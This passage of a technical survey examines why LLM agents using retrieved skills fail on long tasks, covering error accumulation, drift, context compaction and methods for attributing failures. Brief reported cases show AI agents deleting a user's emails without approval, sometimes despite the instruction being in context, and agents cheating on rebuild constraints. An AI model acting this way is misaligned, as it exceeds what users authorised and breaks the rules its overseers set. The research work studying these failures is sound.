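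The main experiments covered customer service at a bank, programming with everyday apps (AppWorld) and office work under written policies (EnterpriseOps-Gym). Claude Opus 5.5 did each task first, then three cheaper models did the same tasks with and without the resulting skills. The skills raised pass rates in all 26 combinations of model, benchmark and reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before acting), by 4.5 to 18.8 points. Some of the bank skills supplied knowledge the agents lacked, because they contained the names of tools that end in numbers an agent could not guess.

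Agents rarely failed because they didn't open a skill. They read at least one skill in 93% to 100% of runs, but still failed 42% to 62% of runs on the office tasks. Many of these failures were due to gaps in the library, because Opus had failed 295 of the 625 office tasks and no skills were made from those. When agents read the skill made from the same task, they passed 63% to 83% of runs. The 17% to 37% of runs that they failed are the best candidates for failures of conversion or later execution, although the skill can also be wrong.

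With skills, fewer office runs ended in a wrong final state, and fewer stopped because the agent lacked information. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached the step limit slightly more often with skills, in 9 to 17 of 1,875 runs compared with 5 to 8 without them. But in AppWorld, skills reduced the average number of steps Claude Haiku 5.5 needed at its highest effort from 18.4 to 14.5.

Chalef and colleagues also counted the office tasks on which skills changed the result. They counted a task as a win if the agent passed at least two of three runs with skills and at most one without, and as a loss if the reverse happened. Each combination of model and effort had 73 to 94 wins and 14 to 32 losses. In 3 to 9 of the losses, the agent had read the skill for that task, and Opus had passed the task.

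These few losses may not be failures to use the skill. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task with or without skills, the task has a 25% chance of counting as a loss. In an AppWorld example, the skill itself was flawed. One version of the task asked for songs that the user had "liked and downloaded", and another for songs "liked or downloaded". The service kept only one rule, so an agent that followed the skill would still get the other version wrong.

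## Drift during long runs

An agent drifts when it departs from an adequate plan or accumulates errors during a long run. Suppose the flood task covers 60 stations and the agent works through them one by one. It compares the first 30 with their flood stages, as the skill instructs, but then uses the action stage for a few stations, miscopies two counts and stops checking for −9999. The agent had the right material and plan, but followed the plan less closely as the run went on.

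Three other failures can produce an equally wrong answer. If the agent invents a cut-off at the first station and uses it throughout, the plan was bad from the start. If it uses the wrong column once while building a table that all 60 stations share, that one decisive error spoils the run even though every later step is correct. If station 40 needs information that the opened skills don't contain and the agent never fetches it, the problem is missing material.

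A long run is not necessarily a sign of drift, because errors may have made the run long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore measure a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it, regardless of how many a particular agent takes.

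### How small errors add up

In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the run. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails nearly two thirds of its runs. The length at which it has an even chance is

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps.

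At 99.9% accuracy, the same formula gives 693 steps.

Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If each step is correct with probability *p* and the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do harm, the chance that a step leaves no lasting error is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). When *p* is 0.99, repairing half the errors raises this chance to 0.995, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. Recovery can therefore improve success as much as greater accuracy does.

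In this model, the agent's error rate stays constant throughout a run. Longer runs fail more often because they give the agent more chances to make a mistake, so a success rate that falls with length doesn't show that errors become more frequent. Researchers have to measure the error rate at each step to find out whether they do.

Steps in real runs are not independent, so the formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose an agent understands the skill and makes no errors in half its runs, but has a 2% chance of error per step in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, yet it passes 57% of 100-step runs because the errors fall in the same runs. On the other hand, one mistake can make the next more likely. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions with wrong answers already in the context. More than 75% of the models'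 wrong choices repeated one of those answers.

### A test with the knowledge and the plan supplied

Failures on long tasks usually combine poor planning, missing knowledge and faulty execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates execution by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. The plan is the one or more words the model receives each turn. The model looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total.

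The tests covered four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, at one word per turn and without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. That failure rate corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below the model's accuracy on the first turn.

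Accuracy also fell over successive turns on a more direct measure. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own last total, even if that total was already wrong, so that an old mistake would not count again. The models were nearly perfect at looking up words and at adding pairs of numbers when they did these separately, but they had difficulty keeping a running total while also looking up words.

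Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it filled up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

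Larger models stayed accurate over longer runs but were no better at handling errors in the history. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. This is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because only the history differed. The inserted errors were artificial, though, so a model's own mistakes might have a stronger or weaker effect.

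The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training for correct results may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or the harness may have protected them when it removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Models that don't reason first also did better when they were shown only the most recent turns. That works for this task, where only the last total matters, but an agent might lose earlier information it needs.

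Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error every 9,800 steps. Models that answered without written reasoning could not get past six words.

The test covers only one half of drift, the accumulation of errors. It supplies new words every turn, so a model can't forget or abandon the plan. For evidence from real tasks, Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. However, they looked for descriptions of an agent repeating its mistakes, and repetition alone doesn't show that the first mistake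 caused the later ones.

### When later steps are harder

An error rate can also rise because the work changes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, again without reasoning. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and identify whether the record's code had appeared before.

The counter was correct in all 8,000 steps of the main experiment, and errors in the sums stayed roughly level. Errors in recognising old codes rose from 0.19% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The increase came from missed codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the run, and from new codes that the model increasingly mistook for old ones. It did not get worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. An overall error rate would have made this look like a general decline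 rather than one part of the task becoming harder.

Serval also tested whether the model would correct a wrong counter. After he added ten to the counter once, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. If the same holds for agents, a harness could prevent some drift by storing important values outside the model and showing them to it again.

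### Newer models and longer tasks

The best models of 2026 make few errors on some tests of long runs. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), models had to write out a complete solution without tools or feedback. Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% for execution, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 95.2%. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute an MD5 hash, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents the result as evidence that the *p*ⁿ formula is too pessimistic.

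Models still do worse on longer chains when the work is less regular. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short chains, and the same was true of Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in the Codex harness, so the decline depends on more than the model. Longer chains are also harder to design, and the scores don't separate failures of design from failures of execution.

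Tests that use realistic work are even longer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data pipeline, with 90 minutes per task. Automatic checks give partial credit, and a task counts as solved if the model earns at least 95% of it. Grok 4.5 did best, solving 13 tasks (28.3%).

Li and colleagues classified 660 unsolved runs and found that 79% ran out of time while the agent was still working. They conclude that agents can take many correct steps but often can't turn them into a finished result. Running out of time doesn't necessarily indicate drift, because a slow agent with a steady error rate would also run out of time, and these runs were far from finished, with average credit between 10% and 35% depending on the model. In another 19%, the agent stopped by itself. Fourteen of those runs had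 already earned at least 75% of the credit, so the agent apparently mistook a nearly complete result for a finished one.

The second version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), allowed three hours and ran the checks every 30 minutes, so it shows what happens during a run. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of 77 tasks (48.1%), but the higher figure comes mostly from new tasks. The model solved 24 of the 30 tasks that require reproducing a program's behaviour from examples, and only 13 of the other 47, nearly all of which come from the first version. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 of those 47, compared with 7 of 46 in July. The longer time limit probably helped, although the researchers had also repaired faults in the tasks.

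Credit seldom fell during a run, which suggests that agents didn't usually drift by undoing their own good work. Only 65 runs ended more than five percentage points below their credit at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position. Another 267 runs gained more than five points after the first half hour. These checks can miss an agent that wanders without breaking anything, since its credit stops rising but doesn't fall. Runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to earn less credit, but among runs that used the full three hours and failed, such repetition was not a reliable sign of how much progress a run had made.

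### Instructions that disappear

Some apparent drift happens because the agent no longer has the information it began with. When a run outgrows the model's context, many harnesses use compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the summary replaces the original text. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the choice of what to keep is made before the next request arrives, so it can't depend on what that request will need.

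*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original program. The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

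The benchmark scores hardly reflected the loss of rules. For the two models with the largest contexts whose runs often needed summaries, scores were similar whether the harness summarised early or late. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the discarded text. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the instructions on what to leave alone. The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first summary, so losing the rules did not start it.

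Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, link the loss of an instruction to an agent's behaviour. They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, they sent a message that told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

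The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, using the same summaries and mailboxes, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, so restoring the missing text prevented more than half of the violations. In the remaining 13, the agent disobeyed an instruction that was in its context. In at least one session the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so a misleading summary may explain some of these violations.

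Losing an instruction partway through a run is a retrieval problem that occurs during execution. The agent received everything it needed at the start, so someone checking the original bundle would find nothing missing and count the violation as an execution failure. But part of the remedy is to store the instruction and deliver it again. Wang and colleagues built a component that keeps such instructions separate from the summary and adds them back. With this component, over 90% of the instructions survived. An opened skill should be easier to recover, since its file usually remains on disk, but the agent has to realise that it needs to read the file again.

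### Needs that arise during the run

An agent may also need something that nobody could have known to ask for at the start. Suppose, at step 40 of the flood task, the agent finds a station whose water level is given as height above sea level but whose flood stage is measured from the base of the gauge. The library has a skill for converting between the two, but nothing in the user's request indicated that it would be needed.

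If the agent doesn't notice the mismatch, or notices it but doesn't search, it has made an execution error. If it searches and finds nothing suitable, the cause is a retrieval miss or a library gap, as at the start of a run. The harness may also offer no way to search again. *Group of Skills*, for instance, describes a system that selects and organises skills before the run and makes no repairs during it. Measuring recall against the original request would miss all of these cases unless the list of gold skills included the conversion skill.

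*PlanBench-XL* (2026) requires agents to search a large collection of tools as they work over many turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% accuracy, while most other models stayed below 60%. A failure can begin with a bad search or with an earlier mistake that led to the wrong search, so the final accuracy doesn't cleanly separate the two causes.

### Why one label per run is not enough

Suppose the user of the flood task also asked the agent to leave out tidal stations, and the run went as follows.

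| Step | What happened | Was the needed material in the context? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | After compaction, the agent counted a tidal station | No, the summary had dropped the instruction | Lost instruction |
| 40 | The agent searched for a way to convert heights, but the search overlooked the right skill | No | Retrieval miss |
| 52 | The agent used action stage for one station | Yes, the threshold skill was still there | Execution error |

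Each of these three mistakes would be enough to fail the run. Labelling the run "execution" would hide two of them, and labelling it "retrieval" would hide the one at step 52. A developer who then improved only the search would see the agent fail again.

Recording what each step needs and what the context contains at that step avoids a forced choice between retrieval and execution. If the agent makes a mistake with all the needed material in context, it misused what it had. If some of the material is missing, the record should show whether it never entered the context or was later lost. Even then, the missing material may not have caused the mistake.

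Wang, Bai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents. They sort failures into seven categories, including forgotten constraints, planning errors and accumulated errors, and a run can fall into several. If an agent plans badly because it forgot a constraint, a tool for tracking constraints would help more than training in planning. In their data, planning and memory failures became more prominent as tasks grew longer.

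Even a single step can need more than one label. Serval originally gave each line of the ledger only one label, chosen by a fixed order of priority. Once the counter was wrong, every later line was labeled a counter error, which hid any mistakes in the sums. This labeling could have produced his finding that irrelevant text harms the counter much more than the sums. He rescored the counter and the sums separately, and the finding held.

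Counting wrong steps can mislead, because one early mistake can make many later steps wrong. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, errors specific to long tasks ranged from 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi K2.6. The largest group was wrong intermediate results that carried over into later turns, and a single bad result can add several turns to that group. Forgotten information was less common. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in runs of 20 to 200 steps, the most frequent mistakes are not the ones that cause runs to fail. Its labels therefore mark the first mistake, but *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models have particular trouble locating the first error in the longest runs.

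## Finding the cause of a single failed run

The last mistake in the record of a failed run may only be a consequence of something that went wrong earlier. Anyone looking for the cause can therefore ask a fixed series of questions, starting with faults outside the agent. For the flood task, they are:

1. Did the infrastructure work? The container must start, and the record must be complete enough to read.
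2. Is the verifier right? It should accept any correct count of flood days.
3. Does the library contain the skills the task needs? If not, there is a library gap.
4. Did the retriever deliver them? If not, this is a retrieval miss.
5. Is the delivered material sufficient? A threshold guide that doesn't explain the −9999 values may not be, depending on the definition.
6. Did the agent open the material?
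7. Did the agent follow it, both in its plan and at every station?

Once the task's needs are listed, an investigator can answer questions 1, 3, 4 and 6 fairly directly from the record and the library. The other three usually take judgement or further runs. In a long run, questions 3 to 7 apply again whenever a new need arises, such as converting heights at step 40.

### Faults outside the agent

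Liu, Li and colleagues ran into several infrastructure faults while testing Graph-of-Skills. Some containers failed to build, some tasks that use ObsPy lacked a compiler, and some logs were incomplete. When a container failed, they rebuilt it and retried up to twice, then excluded the task if it still didn't work.

Part of this check can be automated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* searches the text of 184 records for harness faults without human judgement. Incomplete records can still prevent an answer. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 50 failed runs on web tasks that found no hidden infrastructure fault, but four of the records contained too little information to classify.

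A broken environment can also be the agent's fault. In a case from *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, an agent had to add a module to openpyxl, a spreadsheet package. The project's copy was too old to run, so the agent installed a newer version elsewhere and tested its work against that. The verifier used the project's copy, and the run failed. In another run of the same task, the agent repaired the old copy and passed, so the environment was usable.

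Timeouts need their own rule because either a slow agent or a stalled server can cause one. Liu, Li and colleagues repeat a run that times out before the agent starts, and give a zero to a run that times out after the agent has done substantial work. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead list timeouts among infrastructure failures in *SkillZip*.

The pass rate depends on how timeouts are counted. In Xu and Wu's study of shortened skills, the overall pass rate is 41.7% if the 53 timeouts count as failures and 43.6% if they are omitted. Omitting timeouts can also favor a retriever that slows agents down. Suppose agents pass 40 of 100 runs with each of two retrievers, but 20 runs with the second retriever time out because its bundles are so long. Without the timeouts, the second retriever's pass rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, so it appears ten points better than the first.

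The verifier can be wrong too. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, agents fix real software bugs and automatic tests check the result. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. An agent that fails such a test may have made no mistake, in which case no retriever could have helped it. OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training, so an agent can also pass a test by remembering the solution.

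Every SkillsBench task has a reference solution that passes, but this proves only that the test accepts one correct answer. Finding out whether it accepts others requires comparing the failed check with the wording of the request, or submitting a correct answer built differently.

### The earliest blocking stage

A run can fail at several of the seven questions. The simplest rule is to label it with the first failure. Tan and colleagues used this rule when they tested SkillZip, a system that divides skills into sections, merges sections that recur and delivers only the ones a task needs. They ran it on SkillsBench with the model MiniMax M2.7 and a library of 1,000 skills, and assigned every failed or repaired run to its "earliest blocking stage".

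| Earliest blocking stage | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Retrieval: the search missed a needed section or confused similar skills | 26% |
| Analysis of the skill: the system overlooked a requirement, resource or check | 18% |
| Delivery: the system left out needed text or supplied it too late | 14% |
| Agent execution | 33% |
| Infrastructure | 9% |

The first three stages belong to SkillZip and account for 58% of these runs. The rule avoids counting one problem twice. If the flood agent never receives the threshold skill and then invents a cut-off, the run counts only as a retrieval failure.

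But the rule hides later faults. In the 58% of runs that SkillZip blocked, we can't tell whether the agent would have used the right material well. Suppose it would have failed in half of them anyway. Execution would then be a problem in 62% of all the runs (33% plus 29%), and perfect delivery would fix only 29%. So the 33% is closer to a minimum for execution problems than to an estimate of how common they are.

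Each share also depends on the others. If better retrieval turned all the runs in the first row into passes, execution's share would rise from 33% to 45%, although the agent had not changed. Tan and colleagues include repaired runs, so 33% is not exactly the share of failures that execution caused.

Researchers disagree about how much to blame the first fault for a failed run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends blaming the first upstream failure that the record can support. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) objects that the first mistake didn't necessarily cause the failure, since an early error may be harmless. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compromises by giving each of its 263 failures a primary label for the earliest mistake that explains the outcome, and secondary labels for later problems with their own evidence. A developer can then see, for example,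 that an agent had the wrong material and also failed to check its work.

### The cruise-control task

Liu, Li and colleagues report that agents failed the SkillsBench task adaptive-cruise-control whether they used the whole skill library, search by meaning or Graph-of-Skills. They describe a bundle that included skills for controlling speed, modelling the vehicle and measuring simulation results, but the reward was still zero. They attribute the failure to "long-horizon execution drift or verifier mismatch" and not to poor retrieval. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves open whether the agent's execution or the verifier was at fault.

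It isn't clear which run the paper describes. The four skills it names match the bundle from semantic search. The Graph-of-Skills bundle contained only two of them, along with skills for tuning rules and safety limits. The agent with the whole library did not clearly use any central skill, and it may have failed because it never opened one. The three zero scores could each have a different cause.

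The seven questions don't lead to a firm answer either. Liu, Li and colleagues excluded broken containers, but a run that timed out would also have scored zero. The skills were relevant but may not have been sufficient. The paper doesn't identify a point where the agent drifted from an adequate plan. "Verifier mismatch" could mean that the agent broke a stated requirement, which would be an execution failure, or that the test required something that wasn't in the request, which would not.

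Further runs could separate these explanations.

| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a correct controller that differs from the reference solution | The verifier rejects it | Faulty verifier |
| Repeat the run with the same bundle | The agent passes fairly often | Bad luck in the first run |
| Repeat it with a longer time limit | The pass rate rises | Slow work |
| Give the agent the gold skills in full | The pass rate rises | Insufficient or unopened material |
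| Give a stronger model the same bundle | It passes often | Poor execution by the first agent |
| Restart the failed run from several points | Early restarts pass and late ones fail | A mistake or drift between those points |

Each test needs many runs, because even 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 14%. The stronger model should also attempt the task without skills, because it may not need the bundle.

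### Would the right material have saved the run?

Calling a failed run a retrieval failure means claiming that it would have passed with the right material. Researchers can measure how often an agent passes with and without the right material, but they can't observe the same run under both conditions.

Suppose an agent passes a task 10% of the time with retrieved material and 40% of the time with gold material. Let *A* be the event that a run passes with the retrieved material, and *B* the event that the same run would pass with the gold material. Then P(*A*) = 0.10 and P(*B*) = 0.40. Gold material would rescue the runs in which *B* happens but *A* does not, and the probability of this is

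P(*B* and not *A*) = P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*).

The last term is unknown, but it has limits. It can't be less than 0, and it can't be more than 0.10, because *A* itself happens only 10% of the time. The probability of a rescue is therefore between 0.30 and 0.40. Since 90% of runs fail with retrieved material, the share of failures that gold material would have rescued lies between

0.30 / 0.90 ≈ 33% and 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 44%.

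The share equals the lower figure if every run that passes with retrieved material would also pass with gold material, and the upper figure if none would. If the two outcomes are independent, the share is 40%.

More runs would make the two pass rates more precise but would not narrow this range, because it comes from not knowing how the outcomes are related. Zhang's review of how researchers evaluate skills and tools gives a similar example. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing whether or not it uses a module, the chance that it passes without the module and fails with it can be 0%, 25% or 50%, depending on how the random events in the two runs are linked.

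The range can be much wider. With pass rates of 40% and 60%, as in the earlier comparison of two retrievers, the better retriever would turn between 33% and 100% of the other's failures into passes.

None of this identifies which failures the gold material would have rescued. An investigator could repeat the failed task with gold material and see it pass, but that would be a new run, subject to chance, and one in ten repeats would have passed even with the original bundle. Unless the record of a failure in the first example sets it apart, we can say only that it had roughly a 33% to 44% chance of being a retrieval failure in this sense. The answer is certain only if the agent always passes with gold material, in which case that material would have rescued every failure, or never passes with it, in which case it would have rescued none.

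### How well people and models find the decisive error

Most work on single failures tries only to find where in the record the run went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and treat the earliest decisive error as the cause. Their definition assumes that the agents also act correctly after the corrected step, so it hides later faults, as the earliest-stage rule does.

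Three experts spent about 84 hours finding these errors by hand in the 184 failures, nearly half an hour on each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then gave the records to language models, which either read the whole record at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half they judged to contain the error. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time.

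Models had improved greatly by 2026. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, using a graph of how each step influenced the others, found the exact step in 55.2% of the failures from automatically designed systems and came within three steps in 84%. It found 46.4% with the raw record alone, so better models probably account for much of the progress. But the method also matters, since newer models in *DeFA* (2026) found only 22% to 27% of the steps when they read the record one step at a time. On the harder failures, from a system that people designed, *FALAT* (2026) reached 29.1%.

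The step that caused a failure is still hard to find in long runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of software engineering failures and came within three steps in 48.7%. That may be enough to direct a person to the right part of the record, but neighbouring steps can have different causes. For example, a search may return nothing useful one step before the agent invents a cut-off.

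People also find long records harder. Agreement among the three annotators in *TRAJDEBUG*, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.91 on runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 on programming runs that averaged 120 steps.

Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. As *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out, the 2025 study defined decisive errors by what correcting them would do, but its experts labelled them from the records without testing any corrections. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares such labels with the agent's measured chance of success at different points in the run. A software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 each labelled 30 failed runs mixed with 10 successful ones. Neither found fault with the successful runs, but most of their labels on the failed runs marked steps where the chance of success did not change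 or had already fallen. This was a small test with one human reader, but it suggests that careful readers can agree on a plausible mistake that did not affect the outcome.

High scores can also come from patterns in the labels. In one set of retail tasks, a rule that always names the last step is right 96% of the time, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each of three benchmarks, a predictor that never checks one step against another could match or beat GPT-4.1.

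Creating failures deliberately is one way to get better labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The position of the error is known, but a run can also fail by chance after the change. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* found telltale cues in this collection.

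After correctly locating the step where a run went wrong, an investigator still has to check what was in the agent's context to determine whether retrieval or execution was at fault.

### Comparing a failure with a run that passed

An investigator can compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task. Dong, Gao and colleagues used such pairs in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* to look for failures caused by skills. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, a set of programming tasks. They tried each task with no skill, with the benchmark's own skill, and with up to five similar public skills. They flagged a run with a skill as a possible skill-caused failure if it failed while the run without skills, or with a different skill, passed. They also flagged it if both runs passed but the skill greatly increased the cost.

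This produced 665 candidates. The researchers removed duplicates, cases with too little evidence and cases where the verifier was probably at fault, leaving 307 skill-induced failures. Of these, 125 were failed tasks. The other 182 were passes that used more time and more tokens than the reference run, and more than twice as much of at least one.

The comparison can reveal a specific mistake. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to give net exports as a percentage of GDP. The failed run divided net exports by GDP, and the successful one also multiplied the result by 100. Of the 125 failed tasks, 86 failed because the agent got something the task required wrong or left it out, or, in a few cases, because the skill's procedure left too little time to finish. In another 24, the agent put its work in the wrong place. Only two involved a skill that clearly didn't apply to the task.

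This method is weak because each pass or failure comes from a single run. Even if a skill has no effect, an agent that passes half the time will fail with it and pass without it in a quarter of paired runs. Comparisons between skills produce even more false candidates. With six skills that have no effect and a 50% chance of passing with each, at least one run will pass and at least one will fail on 97% of tasks. The manual review presumably removed many of these cases, but repeating both runs several times would reliably distinguish a mistake that the skill caused from one that the agent would sometimes make anyway, which reading can't do.

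Dong, Gao and colleagues also built SkillTriage, a tool that explains a failure once people have confirmed that a skill caused it. It extracts differences between the two runs, such as where each wrote its files, and GPT-5.5 then chooses a cause from the researchers' list. The final answer is the majority vote of three attempts. SkillTriage exactly matched the manual label for 88.8% of the failed tasks and 72.5% of the costly passes. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 36.8% in each group.

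These results look much better than those for finding the decisive step, but the job is easier. SkillTriage can compare the failed run with a successful one, and it chooses among only seven possible causes, whereas a long record can have more than a hundred steps to choose from. It also doesn't have to decide whether the skill was to blame, which is the hardest part of the diagnosis.

### Changing one step and continuing the run

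The most direct test is to return to the suspected step, correct it and let the agent continue. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, annotators replaced the faulty reasoning or code without looking at the official fix, kept everything before it and resumed the run. *TrajAudit* notes that success after such a correction doesn't prove that the step was the only cause.

One way to save money is to change the step and reuse the rest of the old record. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested a version of this shortcut on SWE-bench Verified. She stopped runs at 30% and 70% of their length, restored the environment by repeating the recorded actions, and continued with a different model. As a control, she continued from the same points with the original model. The restoration rebuilt 707 of 708 runs exactly.

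Changing the model altered between 61% and 94% of the later actions. After an early change, about three quarters of the runs differed from the original at the next action. The record of the original run then describes files and results that the new run never produces. The same problem should arise when an investigator adds a missing skill, because an agent that now has the official flood stages will not use the cut-off it invented in the original run.

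Gonuguntla also tried to predict the outcome of each change from complete earlier runs of the two models. The predictions matched the real outcomes at least 96.6% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. The method predicted failure for all three changes that led to success, and the two runs it predicted would succeed both failed. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the two small models passed at most 3% of tasks, but high overall agreement can't justify using these predictions in place of real runs.

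An investigator must also continue the run without any change, as a control. Even at temperature zero, the smaller model departed from its original actions in more than 90% of the controls, and the larger one in about half. None of the 359 controls changed from failure to success or the reverse, but pass rates were so low that there was little chance of this happening. An agent that passes more often would sometimes recover without any correction.

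Suppose the investigator restores a failed flood run to the moment before the agent invented its cut-off. From there, 12 of 20 continuations pass with the threshold skill added, and 2 of 20 pass without it. The skill raises the chance of success at that point from about 10% to about 60%. If those rates were exact, the skill would fix between 56% and 67% of the continuations that fail without it.

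## Measuring each component's share by replacing it

Adding a missing skill and restarting a failed run tests the cause of one failure. To measure how much retrieval and execution each contribute across a benchmark, researchers replace one of them on every task and compare pass rates.

### Oracle conditions and component swaps

In a component swap, researchers replace one part of the system and hold the rest fixed. Let μ(*r*, *e*) be the average pass rate with retriever *r* and executor *e*, meaning the model and harness that use what the retriever delivers. Replacing *r* with *r*′ changes the pass rate by

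μ(*r*′, *e*) − μ(*r*, *e*).

An oracle condition gives the agent the gold material, as a perfect retriever would. The resulting rise in the pass rate is therefore roughly the most that better retrieval could add for that executor.

A new component may also use more computation. Zhang counts the extra computation as part of the component's effect when the question is whether to install it. Whether the same computation would help more elsewhere is a separate question. Zhang cites a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which the gains from added components often disappeared once the agent without them could take 15 steps instead of 10.

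Suppose an agent passes 40% of runs with retrieved skills and 70% with gold skills. Better retrieval could add about 30 points, but the 30% of runs that still fail are not necessarily execution failures. The gold skills may leave out something the task needs, or the verifier may reject correct results. Someone has to look at the failures to tell these causes apart.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly when all the labelled documents were in its prompt, but 14.58% when it had to search with BM25, a standard keyword method. Annotators reviewed the roughly 54 questions it got wrong with the labelled documents and confirmed that those documents were enough to answer them. The paper therefore attributes these failures to the model's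 reasoning.

A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, answered 83.25% of questions correctly in the oracle condition. About 50 of its 139 errors occurred because the documents were too long for its context window. These were failures of delivery, which the oracle condition was meant to eliminate.

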